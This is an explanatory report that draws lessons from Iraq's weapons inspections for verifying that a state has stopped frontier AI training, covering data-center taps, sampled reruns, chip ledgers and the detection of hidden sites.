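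| Chemical | No new banned activity, but large gaps in the old accounts | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and only a few old munitions turned up |
| Biological | No new banned activity, but about 10,000 liters of anthrax presumed missing | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992, and probably its bulk agent too |
| Missiles | A new missile over the range limit, and about 50 old warheads missing | No evidence that Iraq kept Scud-type missiles after 1991, but designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometers |

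Staff took some of the missing anthrax to Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad, in 1991, and later treated it with chemicals and dumped it there. According to The Washington Times (2005), the site was inside grounds surrounded by a Special Republican Guard barracks. The staff never declared this. They told the Iraq Survey Group that they had been too scared to tell the regime they had dumped anthrax within sight of one of the main presidential palaces. They also thought that a new story would only complicate matters with the UN.

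UNMOVIC had therefore been right that Iraq was lying about the anthrax, but probably wrong that a large amount had survived. Like UNMOVIC, the Iraq Survey Group could not determine how much of each agent Iraq had produced, put into weapons, or destroyed, or how many weapons it had filled.

Some of the missing weapons may never have existed. Iraq declared that it had destroyed 157 biological bombs at the Aziziyah firing range, but by March 2003 excavators had found the remains of only 128, leaving 29 unaccounted for. Bilal later said that the figure of 157 came from the officer's diary and was wrong, and that the true number was 133 or 134. If he is right, most of the 29 never existed, and Iraq spent years under suspicion over an error in its own declaration. The Iraq Survey Group did not fully accept his account and still listed at least 25 bombs as missing.

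The best evidence that the weapons were gone is a letter that Iraq never meant outsiders to see. After Kamel defected in August 1995, Husam Amin, who headed the agency that dealt with the inspectors, wrote to Saddam's son Qusay listing the secrets Kamel might reveal. Amin mentioned undeclared production of germ agents and when the weapons were really destroyed, but no surviving weapons. He was warning the regime about what might be exposed, so he had every reason to include hidden weapons if he knew of any. Their absence is therefore much stronger evidence than another public denial.

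The search also discredited some prewar intelligence. Several governments had given UNMOVIC fairly consistent reports about germ factories on trucks, but UNMOVIC could not speak to their sources. The Iraq Survey Group interviewed more than 60 people and concluded that the main source was unreliable. Two suspicious trailers captured in 2003 were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

The group also judged that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once UN sanctions ended. It estimated that Iraq could have made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months, and started a basic biological program within a few weeks or months of deciding to. Iraq's claim to have no weapons was therefore much stronger than any claim that it would need a long time to make new ones.

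Saddam's intentions are less certain than his capabilities. The group found no written plan to revive the weapons programs, and relied mainly on what he and his officials said in captivity. Charles Duelfer, who led the investigation, argued that the lack of documents wasn't evidence either way, because Saddam often gave guidance without writing it down. That is fair, but it means the case that he intended a revival depends on other evidence. That evidence is fairly strong for missiles, since Iraq had drawn up long-range designs and built larger test facilities. It is weaker for nuclear weapons, because the group found no concerted effort to restart that program, although the regime had raised scientists' pay to keep them.

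### Why did Iraq go on looking guilty?

Missing records and earlier lies explain much of the inspectors' distrust. Even an occupying force with prisoners to question could not account for all the weapons, so no Iraqi government could have done so in 2003, however honest it had become. With records this poor, anomalies were weak evidence of whether Iraq was guilty. But the missing records don't explain why officials kept telling lies they could have corrected.

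One explanation is that Saddam wanted some doubt to remain. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Duelfer's team concluded he had followed a strategy of deliberate ambiguity, mainly to deter Iran. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had helped save Iraq in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. Many of his senior officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq still had such weapons.

The officers' uncertainty fits a bluff, but it also fits the ordinary secrecy of a dictatorship. Duelfer warned that Saddam's only motive for talking to his interrogator was to shape his legacy, and a clever bluff makes a better legacy than a failure to prove the truth. Iraq also weakened any bluff by officially denying that it had the weapons, letting the inspectors back in and starting to destroy its newest missiles. PBS (2004) reported that Duelfer saw the return of the inspectors as a "key indicator" that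 Iraq had no large stockpiles. A wish to keep others guessing may have made Saddam less eager to clear up every doubt, but it does not explain the lie about Radwaniyah, which his scientists said they told partly because they feared him.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains more of the evidence. A state that has cheated and then stopped still has old lies to correct. Each correction shows that an earlier declaration was false, which makes the coalition suspect that more is hidden and keeps sanctions in place. If the state sticks to its old story, the contradictions remain and so do the sanctions. Iraq was in this position from 1991 to 2003.

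The events of 1995 fit this well. Iraq's biggest disclosures led to more intrusive inspections, because the UN became warier of anything Iraq admitted. The disclosures are an imperfect test, however, because Iraq made them after a defector had forced it to. Nobody knows how the Security Council would have responded if Iraq had volunteered a full confession in 1992.

Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam could not fully control the people who carried out his policy. According to the Belfer Center's announcement of her seminar, *Cheater's Dilemma*, officials still acted as if they had something to hide after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. The anthrax at Radwaniyah is a clear example, because the scientists who knew the truth risked punishment at home if they told it, even if telling it might have helped Iraq. Iraqi leaders also had reason to resent the inspections, since they associated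 the inspectors' presence with continued sanctions, as the Iraq Survey Group notes. A government that closed an AI program could have the same trouble with its own staff if a laboratory director had hidden an unauthorized training run from it.

### Had Washington already decided?

Kelley thinks that by 2003 Iraq's cooperation no longer mattered. In his account, Iraq "completely reversed course" and cooperated extensively in a futile attempt to delay an invasion. Much of the intelligence that governments gave the inspectors in 2002 repeated ten-year-old suspicions that had long been resolved. The IAEA team concluded that inexperienced American analysts were recycling old information and that nobody cared about its findings as long as they justified sanctions.

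Kelley's argument is strongest on the nuclear program, which he knew at first hand. Inspectors had found no revived program, yet the invasion went ahead. Iraq let inspectors back in 2002, but its cooperation on its other weapons programs had serious gaps. It named fewer than 132 experts and technicians from its entire chemical weapons program, while UNMOVIC knew of more than 325 people at a single establishment. In February 2003 it was still giving UNMOVIC papers defending its account of the anthrax. The Iraq Survey Group also heard that, weeks before the inspectors returned, officials had collected 16 boxes of documents showing discrepancies in the chemical and biological accounts, for the intelligence service to hide or destroy.

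Whether better records would have prevented the war depends on why the United States invaded, which scholars still dispute. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. The first holds that the United States invaded mainly to protect itself from Iraq's suspected weapons and links to terrorists, and the second that it invaded mainly to preserve and extend its dominance. If the second school is right, no proof of disarmament would have prevented the war.

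The security explanation leaves more room for evidence. Scholars writing on the blog Duck of Minerva argue that Washington mainly wanted to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, so the clean nuclear inspections should have mattered. But American officials who remembered 1995 could dismiss a clean result as another failure to find something. They may also have become less willing to accept any remaining doubt after the attacks of September 11, 2001, although the attacks had no bearing on how much anthrax Iraq had poured away ten years earlier. Duelfer thought that Saddam might still have been in power in 2004 without the attacks.

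The timing supports Kelley. UNMOVIC finished its list of steps Iraq could still take on March 6, 2003, and the invasion began on March 20. Two weeks was far too little time to dig up bomb fragments, interview hundreds of scientists and trace missing chemicals. When the inspectors left, Iraq had not finished destroying the missiles that UNMOVIC had banned in February.

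## How could a state show that its known data centers have stopped training frontier models?

When South Africa stopped building nuclear bombs, inspectors could see that its workshops had emptied. They would not see this at a data center that stopped training models but kept serving them.

The closing state has three options for a known site:

| Option | What it proves about the site | What it costs the state | How soon training could resume |
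|---|---|---|---|
| Switch it off and seal it | The chips do no work at all while the power is off | All inference there, while the idle chips lose value | Soon after somebody breaks the seals |
| Remove the chips | The site cannot train anything | All inference there, and perhaps the chips too | When the state gets chips again |
| Keep it running for inference under inspection | Only as much as the checks can show | The cost of inspection, and some risk to secrets | Almost at once |

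Sealing a site is the easiest option to check. If 10,000 H100 chips need about 10 megawatts, a site with 100,000 of them needs about 100 megawatts, so a meter on the supply line would quickly show whether they were running. The coalition would know if a seal was broken, but the state could restart training before the coalition had agreed on a response.

Removing the chips makes a restart slower, as removing nuclear equipment did in Libya. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 cost around $3 billion, and a state that shreds that many can't easily reverse the decision. If the chips leave in working order, the coalition has to monitor them somewhere else.

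If the state needs 40,000 of its 100,000 chips for inference, it could seal or scrap the other 60,000. Inspectors would then have less running hardware to watch, and any secret training on the chips still running would be slower.

### What inspectors must establish at a running site

Baker and colleagues split the checking of known data centers into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the state described its declared work accurately (correctness) and that this work accounts for everything the chips did (completeness). These are the same two tests as before, applied to a single data center. A log of a billion genuine chatbot answers would be correct, but it would be incomplete if it left out a training run that used the same chips at night.

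### Recording what goes in and out

Inspectors would start by placing a network tap, a device that copies the data on a cable without interrupting it, at the boundary of the site. Users' questions, the models' answers and the operators' commands cross that boundary. A secret training run would normally leave traces there because data and instructions have to enter the site, and the new model or its answers have to leave it.

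The tap turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anybody alters the data and that nobody can turn back into the original. Inspectors receive the hashes but not the data, which the state keeps. If they later ask for the data behind a hash, the state can't substitute something more innocent, because the substitute's hash wouldn't match. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a version in which inspectors also receive the packet headers, which carry routing information.

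Agreeing on who should build the tap is harder. The state will fear that a foreign device leaks its secrets, and the inspectors will fear that a domestic one omits data. Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to make electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which neither side has to trust the other's processors, because the processors check one another's hashes. A simple piece of fused glass can split the light in an optical cable so that both sides see the same data. The state can recompute every hash and confirm that the tap sent the inspectors nothing else.

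Cankaya estimates that taps at the boundary would add less than 0.01 percent to the cost of a data center, and that taps on the much faster cables inside would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent, even if they recorded only a sample. The parts exist, and the German stock exchange already uses similar devices to record trading. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's July 2026 test report, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, two groups have prototyped taps for AI. The complete arrangement of mutually suspicious processors still needs engineering work and testing by people trying to defeat it.

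Even a perfect tap records only what passes through it, so somebody could still carry a model out on a drive. *A system overview* therefore assumes that guards and cameras track who enters the building and which devices they touch, and that sensors monitor for radio and sound signals.

### Rerunning a random sample

Because hashes alone don't show what the chips were doing, inspectors would pick some hashes at random after the work was finished, and the state would bring the matching data into a closed room inside its own data center. *A system overview* recommends at least three small computer clusters in that room: one that the state trusts, one that the inspectors trust, and one from a third party. Each cluster reruns the declared computation, and if they all agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

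The prompts and model weights stay in the building, but machines that the inspectors trust handle them. That handling is the riskiest part of the scheme for an honest state, because even a tiny leak could reveal something valuable.

A state that can't produce data to match a hash has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different answer is more ambiguous, since the cause could be a false declaration or an ordinary fault. Rounding alone can cause a mismatch, because chips round their results as they add long lists of numbers. Adding the numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and that tiny difference can change which word a model outputs.

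*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows how to remove this source of error on Nvidia hardware without slowing inference. The operator has to log the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was spread across chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. The method doesn't work if the software lets chips add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya demonstrated exact reruns on Qwen3 4B, a small model, with software not built for speed.

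In the discussion under *A system overview*, a critic objected that one unpredictable component in the software would prevent exact reruns. Cankaya replied that several widely used inference systems already give identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the one before. For a state closing its program, inference is what matters, because the state claims to be doing no frontier training that anyone would need to rerun.

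Cryptography might one day replace the closed room. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the weights or the prompt. These proofs are slow to produce, and one system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) by a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could still prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model of that size, which would be plenty for a random sample. Making such proofs reproduce the chips' exact rounding remains an open problem.

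### How many samples are enough?

Suppose that 1 percent of the recorded work is undeclared training, and that inspectors rerun *n* items chosen at random. Each item has a 99 percent chance of being genuine, so the chance that all of them are is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

**chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.99ⁿ**

| Items rerun | Chance of a catch if 1% is undeclared | Chance of a catch if 0.1% is undeclared |
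|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Practically 100% | 95% |

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the data center. Three hundred work as well for a billion requests as for a million, so the closed room can be small.

Repeating the checks every day helps even more. One percent of the capacity of a site with 100,000 H100s is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which would need about twelve days to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If inspectors reran 300 items a day, they would check 3,600 in that time, and the chance of missing every false one would be practically zero.

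This depends on assumptions that a cheating state would try to break. The state must not be able to predict which items the inspectors will choose, so it has to hand over the hashes before they draw the sample. Every false item must also fail its rerun. If only half do, inspectors who sample 300 items will catch a cheat 78 percent of the time instead of 95.

The 1 percent is a share of the items in the record, so sampling cannot find work that was never recorded. A small share of the items could also account for a large share of the computing. If one item in a million could contain a tenth of the site's work, 300 samples would almost certainly miss it, so an agreement has to cap the computing behind each item.

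Finally, the example assumes that genuine items always pass. If one genuine item in a thousand fails because of a glitch, an honest state will set off at least one alarm in 26 percent of audits of 300 items. A coalition member who initially put the chance of cheating at 30 percent should raise it only to 61 percent after an alarm. *A system overview* cites Iraq as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs, and recommends that both sides measure the usual rate of false alarms and agree on a procedure for investigating them. Otherwise, a cheating state could pass off real violations as glitches.

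### Limiting the traffic between chips

To check completeness, inspectors can use the fact that training moves far more data between groups of chips than inference does. Developers normally train a large model on many groups of chips at once, each working on different data. The groups must then combine their corrections to the model's weights, and one full set of corrections is about as large as the model. Groups that only run inference exchange almost no data with one another. Limiting the traffic between groups could therefore severely slow ordinary training while barely affecting inference.

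For DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training would need roughly 100 gigabytes a second in and out of each group, and inference about 1 megabyte. They tested the idea on two machines with two older Nvidia chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text requests averaged around 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes.

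They also tried DiLoCo, a published training method in which the groups synchronize much less often. It reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, and the monitor flagged it.

Inspectors would see only how much data moved and when, and the contents could stay encrypted. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple software monitors within a few weeks. But their prototype ran on the operator's machines, so the operator could easily have faked the readings. A rival state would need separate hardware that the operator couldn't alter. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit on data traffic, so inspectors would have to allow exceptions.

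Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem, because most of its computing is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether traffic limits would stop it, and a test on four chips running small models can't answer that. A state could do much of its work on improving a model through reinforcement learning.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* goes further, proposing to divide a data center into groups of about 72 chips and limit each group's traffic and memory. Users' requests would go to groups at random, so that an operator couldn't use them to pass work between groups. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as long. By its figures, such a run would use about 10^27 FLOP, which is Forethought's limit, and would normally occupy 32,000 chips for three months. A 350-fold slowdown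 would stretch that to nearly 90 years.

That figure deserves caution because Lucid Computing generated the analysis behind it with an AI research tool and has not yet built the system or let anyone attack it. The company also concedes that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than today's frontier and for entirely new training methods. The design would therefore be much less useful for verifying compliance with MIRI's far lower limit. Honest operators would also have to move tasks like web searches and running code outside the groups.

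### Accounting for memory and power

A secret training run has to keep its half-finished model somewhere, so inspectors can also check what the machines are storing. They would have the operator fill all the memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the inspectors supply. They would then ask for the numbers stored at random locations, with a deadline too short for the operator to recalculate them. A machine that passes has almost no room left for anything else, and the operator can reload the approved model after the check. All connected machines must do this at the same time, or the operator could move data from one to another.

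Inspectors learn nothing about the state's models or users from a memory wipe, but the machines can't serve anybody while it runs. *Memory Wipes*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, reports tests on a hobbyist computer and on hardware with Nvidia's H200 chips. Scaling up from these, the firm estimates that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full wipe. The firm is now considering data centers that keep their disks apart from the chips, which would make frequent wipes more practical.

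Inspectors could also compare the total computing that the declared requests needed with what the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating that capacity with sensors such as power meters. A large gap would mean that hidden work was possible, but it wouldn't prove that any took place, because inference often leaves part of a chip idle.

The cheapest check is to infer the type of work from readings such as power use, temperature and memory activity. *A system overview* describes an AI inspector that Hausenloy and Li built on Anthropic's Claude to read such measurements and give a verdict. In their demonstration, it distinguished training from inference and classified models by size. The readings show how busy a site is but keep the contents of its work secret. The chips themselves report many of these readings, so their owner could falsify them. Meters outside the chips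 are harder to tamper with, but an operator can still schedule training so that its power use looks like that of other work. Inspectors could still use the readings to decide where to look more closely.

### Proofs of compartmentalization

A rerun confirms that a particular program produced a given output. Determining whether that program was training a model could still require reading secret or deliberately confusing code. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes a test based on the structure of the work instead of the code.

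Roughly speaking, work is compartmentalized if it divides into many small pieces, each of which the operator can reproduce from a fixed starting point with a small input and limited computing. Inference is compartmentalized because each answer depends only on a finished model and the user's prompt. Even a million-token prompt takes up only about 2 megabytes.

Frontier training lacks the property because the final weights depend on all the training data. Reproducing a model trained on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much input as that long prompt. Dividing the run into single steps doesn't solve this, because each step takes the partly trained model from the previous step as input. For a very large model, that input can be 10 to 20 terabytes, millions of times the size of the prompt.

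In outline, the protocol works like this:

1. The state commits to a fixed model and inference program by handing over their hash.
2. Taps record hashes of the traffic in and out of each group of chips.
3. The state divides the traffic into pairs, each with an input and the output that it produced.
4. Inspectors choose pairs at random, and the state reruns them within agreed limits on the size of the data and the amount of computing.

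The inspectors only compare hashes and check the limits, so the reruns can happen on the state's own machines, and its prompts, weights and code stay secret. The cap on each pair also rules out the single enormous item that could invalidate the sampling example.

The paper's main result is an argument that a data center could not pass this test while carrying out a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to cheat. The argument is attractive because training needs far more input than the test allows. If it needs a million times more, a method that needs a hundred times less would still fail the test. But the test covers only traffic that the taps record, so it shares their weaknesses.

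Inspectors would also have to approve any replacement of the fixed model and ask where the new weights came from, because the weights are a huge input that no user sent. This should be easier with a state that has given up frontier training than with an ordinary AI company, because such a state has little reason to load new frontier models unless it buys them from abroad.

### How strict would the checks have to be?

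Weak checks might hardly slow secret training at all. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three thresholds. Its author would want inspectors to reach at least one of them before being confident that inspection would substantially slow training with today's methods:

- Inspectors can account for more than 95 percent of the computing.
- They have the machines' memory wiped every few minutes.
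- Their reruns are accurate enough that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic's capacity could carry hidden data.

The author originally knew of no prototype that met any of these. In a later note, the author calls the measures feasible at short notice, names reruns and accounting for memory as probably workable, and expects prototypes of some of the measures within a few months.

The published tests support this only in part. Amodo Design's 43 minutes, which doesn't include the disks, is far too long for a wipe every few minutes. Reruns look more promising, because an exact rerun should explain everything in a model's answers. But a real data center also sends and receives a lot of traffic unrelated to users' requests, and inspectors would have to explain that as well.

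These thresholds are about slowing training, whereas the closing state claims to have stopped it. A large enough slowdown could still satisfy the coalition. If the checks slowed training a hundredfold, a secret run that would otherwise reach MIRI's limit in twelve days would take more than three years, giving inspectors that long to notice it. New training methods could shorten the delay, so the coalition would need to review the checks regularly.

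The technical checks are still unfinished, but Baker and colleagues point out that interviews and whistleblower programs could start with little preparation. A state that wanted to be believed in 2026 would therefore do best to seal or remove as many chips as it could spare. It could keep a smaller number running for inference, under whatever checks were ready, and let inspectors question the staff.

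### Could anybody check Anthropic's delay?

Anthropic has already made a much smaller claim of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment while continuing smaller-scale research.

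An outsider could not confirm from satellite pictures or electricity bills that Anthropic has not started a frontier training run, because serving customers and running experiments should keep its data centers busy either way. Somebody with access to the company's job schedules and staff could check much more easily, since a frontier run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and many employees would know about it. The outside auditor that Anthropic has agreed to hire under the White House accord might get such access, but none of the accord's reported terms requires an auditor to confirm that no such run has started.

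## How could inspectors rule out hidden chips and secret training sites?

Checks at declared data centers can't reveal a site the state left out, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips as a separate task. Inspectors can try to account for all the chips or look for the buildings that hold them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend doing both but expect tracking chips to work better. A secret data center may be hard to find, and several small ones can train a model together, but AI chips come from a supply chain narrow enough to monitor.

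### Building a chip ledger

A chip ledger works like South Africa's uranium balance. Every chip that a state acquired must have left the country, broken down or still be there:

**chips that should be there = imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − exports − failed and scrapped chips**

Inspectors compare the number of chips a state should have with the number they count on site. Suppose a state has imported 700,000 chips, made 350,000 and obtained 50,000 from smugglers. It has exported 30,000 and scrapped 60,000, so it should have 1,010,000. If inspectors count one million, 10,000 chips are missing, or about 1 percent of the expected total.

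Nvidia has already made a small count of this kind. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a chip-smuggling study by the research group Epoch AI, cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

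Imported chips are the easiest to check because their sellers keep records. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could also compare chip sales with sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. Only three companies make it, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so a chip company that hid part of its output would need one of them to hide the matching memory sales. To check domestic production, inspectors would need the same records from the state's own factories, and the state could alter those more easily.

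Scrap is the easiest entry to abuse, because a state can write off a working chip as dead. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites a large training run at Meta in which hardware failed about once per 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a million chips running all year would have about 175,000 failures. Engineers could fix many of them, but if 6 percent ended with a discarded chip, the state would scrap more than 10,000 chips a year, as many as are missing in the example. An honest state should keep its dead chips until inspectors have checked the serial numbers.

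Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Unless their owners come forward, inspectors have to estimate the number from court cases and press reports.

### China's ledger in 2026

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, is close to a public chip ledger for one of the two countries that matter most. The estimate is in H100 equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed relative to an H100.

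| Entry | Estimate in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' public filings |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Chinese companies' reports |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | A simulation based on reported cases |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | A simulation based on known projects, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
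| Failed chips | None | None | None |

The total is about 2.8 million. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated it from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same number. Its author concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Estimates of domestic production are uncertain partly because they convert chip counts into computing power. ChinaTalk converts Huawei's production of about 1.25 million units of its two main AI chips into 700,000 H100 equivalents, but nobody has established how well those chips perform in practice. Inspectors could avoid this problem by listing chips by model and serial number, though they would still need each model's speed to work out what a given number of missing chips could do.

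Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. Epoch AI added up alleged cases of chips leaving legal channels, which came to almost 300,000, and scaled up the total to account for unnoticed cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

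That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of chip diversion is discovered, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A single new case can change the result a lot. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot by executives of the server company Supermicro, an increase seven times the number of missing chips in the example.

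These are outsiders' estimates, and a state closing its program could narrow them by ordering owners to declare their chips. Epoch AI notes that selling such chips is legal within China, so sellers there may risk little at home by telling the truth. The coalition could then compare the declared serial numbers with the manufacturers' lists, as inspectors did with machine tools in Iraq.

Rented chips need a separate count because they are in other countries, whose governments would have to do the counting. Cloud companies might also have to share customer records, since a developer could split a training run among several of them, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Rahman's calculations suggest that these delays hardly matter.

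### What could 10,000 missing chips do?

An H100 in a training run performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its rated speed. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so 10,000 missing H100s could deliver:

**10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP**

Newer chips make the same gap more dangerous. By Rahman's figures, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips is rated at 162 × 10^15 operations a second. At the same 40 percent utilization, each chip would perform about 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

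| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of 10,000 missing chips in 90 days | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days (MIRI's limit) | 320 | 143 |
| Chips needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days (Forethought's limit) | 320,000 | 143,000 |

The missing H100s could break MIRI's limit about 30 times over in three months, but would need almost eight years to reach Forethought's. Two racks of GB200s would be enough to break MIRI's limit in three months.

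A state willing to train for longer would need fewer chips. Over two years, 40 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP and 40,000 could reach 10^27. With GB200s, it would need 18 chips to reach the lower total and 18,000 to reach the higher one.

A ledger with an error of 1 percent could therefore be accurate enough under Forethought's limit for a state with a million chips. Even if all 10,000 missing chips were GB200s, they would need three and a half years to reach the limit, although each new generation of chips would shorten that time. The same ledger would not be accurate enough under MIRI's limit, because inspectors would have to account for all but a few dozen of the million chips. Ordinary errors in the scrap records could be hundreds of times larger than that.

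Public records of China's chips have an error far above 1 percent. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips alone spans a range of 1.3 million H100 equivalents, and that many H100s could reach Forethought's limit in about three weeks. A coalition would need much better records than outsiders have now, whichever limit it chose.

The size of the country's chip stock matters too, because a 1 percent error in a stock of ten million is 100,000 chips. An agreement would do better to state the allowed error as a number of chips of a specified speed than as a percentage.

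### Keeping the ledger up to date

Once inspectors have made a reliable first count of AI chips, keeping it up to date should be easier. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data center. Inspectors would then need to search only for hidden chips that already existed when the agreement began.

If tracking failed, the parties could stop making new chips, since only a handful of factories produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. A secret factory would become more feasible if the agreement's limit fell so low that less advanced chips were enough to exceed it.

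Inspectors also have to make sure chips stay where they were counted. Scher and Thiergart suggest visits and security cameras, which could start immediately if the state let inspectors in. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server that sent the message. But a secret key identifies each chip, and a state that extracted the key could send replies from somewhere else. Rahman adds that today's chips lack such a location system, and that engineers could not add it to many of those already in use.

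### Looking for the buildings

Public sources are much better at showing who owns AI chips than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located data centers holding only 15 percent of the total. Another systematic search of public data, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found more than 500 systems but covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. Both searches concentrated on large systems, so a determined search for small ones could find more.

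Large sites are conspicuous because they use so much power. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The table scales that figure down and assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed:

| H100s at one site | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | A very large power supply and cooling plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
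| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers at a fairly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |

Satellites can reveal a data center by its cooling equipment, because nearly all the power it uses turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters but need cooling equipment normally found on a much larger building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the mismatch between building size and cooling equipment mostly disappears.

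The evidence for a cutoff near 10,000 chips is thin. It comes from one test, in which a program that classifies satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, and aircraft can take sharper pictures from more angles, but a state can close its airspace to them.

The test also used data centers that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they don't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

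Inspectors could use infrared cameras to look for a data center's heat, though a state could try to disguise it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an extreme case, a seabed data center with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s. It concludes that such a site is technically feasible only under demanding conditions, and that thermal detection would probably work only in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones and small robotic submarines look more promising, especially if the parties agree to host them in areas where such a site is likely.

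Inspectors could search electricity records for hidden data centers, which draw a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to check one by one. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a steady load, so they would produce false alarms. There could be as many as 30,000 data centers at about 1 megawatt, and a site drawing 0.1 megawatts looks like any of millions of ordinary business customers. Inspectors would also depend on the power companies' records, which a state could falsify if it controlled the companies.

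Inspectors may notice a hidden site more easily during its construction. Underwater data centers would need pressure vessels, which few companies can make, and power cables, which specialized ships lay while broadcasting their positions. The paper on such sites rates these two signs as the most effective ways to detect them. On land, inspectors could ask suppliers who had bought large chillers and transformers. This would help less with small sites, which can use the same cooling equipment as a supermarket.

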